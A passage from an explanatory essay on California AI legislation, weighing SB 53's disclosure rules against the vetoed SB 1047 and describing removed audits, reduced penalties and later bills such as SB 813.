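Anthropic, which supported SB 53, argued that California ended up with a better law, contrasting the new disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* quotes Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, calling SB 53 "a positive step". A law that leading developers accept is more likely to survive and to spread to other states. There is also a good argument for requiring disclosure first when nobody can yet measure these risks well, because legislators need the information to write stricter rules later. SB 53 also avoids holding developers responsible for modifications they could not control, a problem that troubled the committee's staff in 2024.

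The opposite argument is that California gave up the parts of SB 1047 that could have stopped a dangerous release. Under SB 53, a company whose own tests show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon may still release it, provided it discloses the results and follows its framework. If the framework prohibits the release, the company can weaken it and publish a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty for a violation is less than 1% of the cost of a $140 million training run. The veto also delayed legislation by a year, during which models became much more capable.

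Both readings are partly right. SB 53 is better for the researchers and small companies Li wanted to protect, but it gives the public less protection from the dangers her article left out. The veto accounts for only part of what California lost. In July 2025, the Assembly committee's version of SB 53 still required yearly outside audits starting in 2030. In September, the legislature removed the audits to meet opponents' concerns and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The audits were in line with the report Li had co-led, so her later advice supported a stronger law than the one Newsom signed.

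Some of the missing safeguards may return. Wiener has predicted that audit requirements could come back under the next governor. Newsom has since signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent assessments of AI risks, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a state senator have also introduced a bill to slow down AI development. That bill goes well beyond anything in SB 1047.
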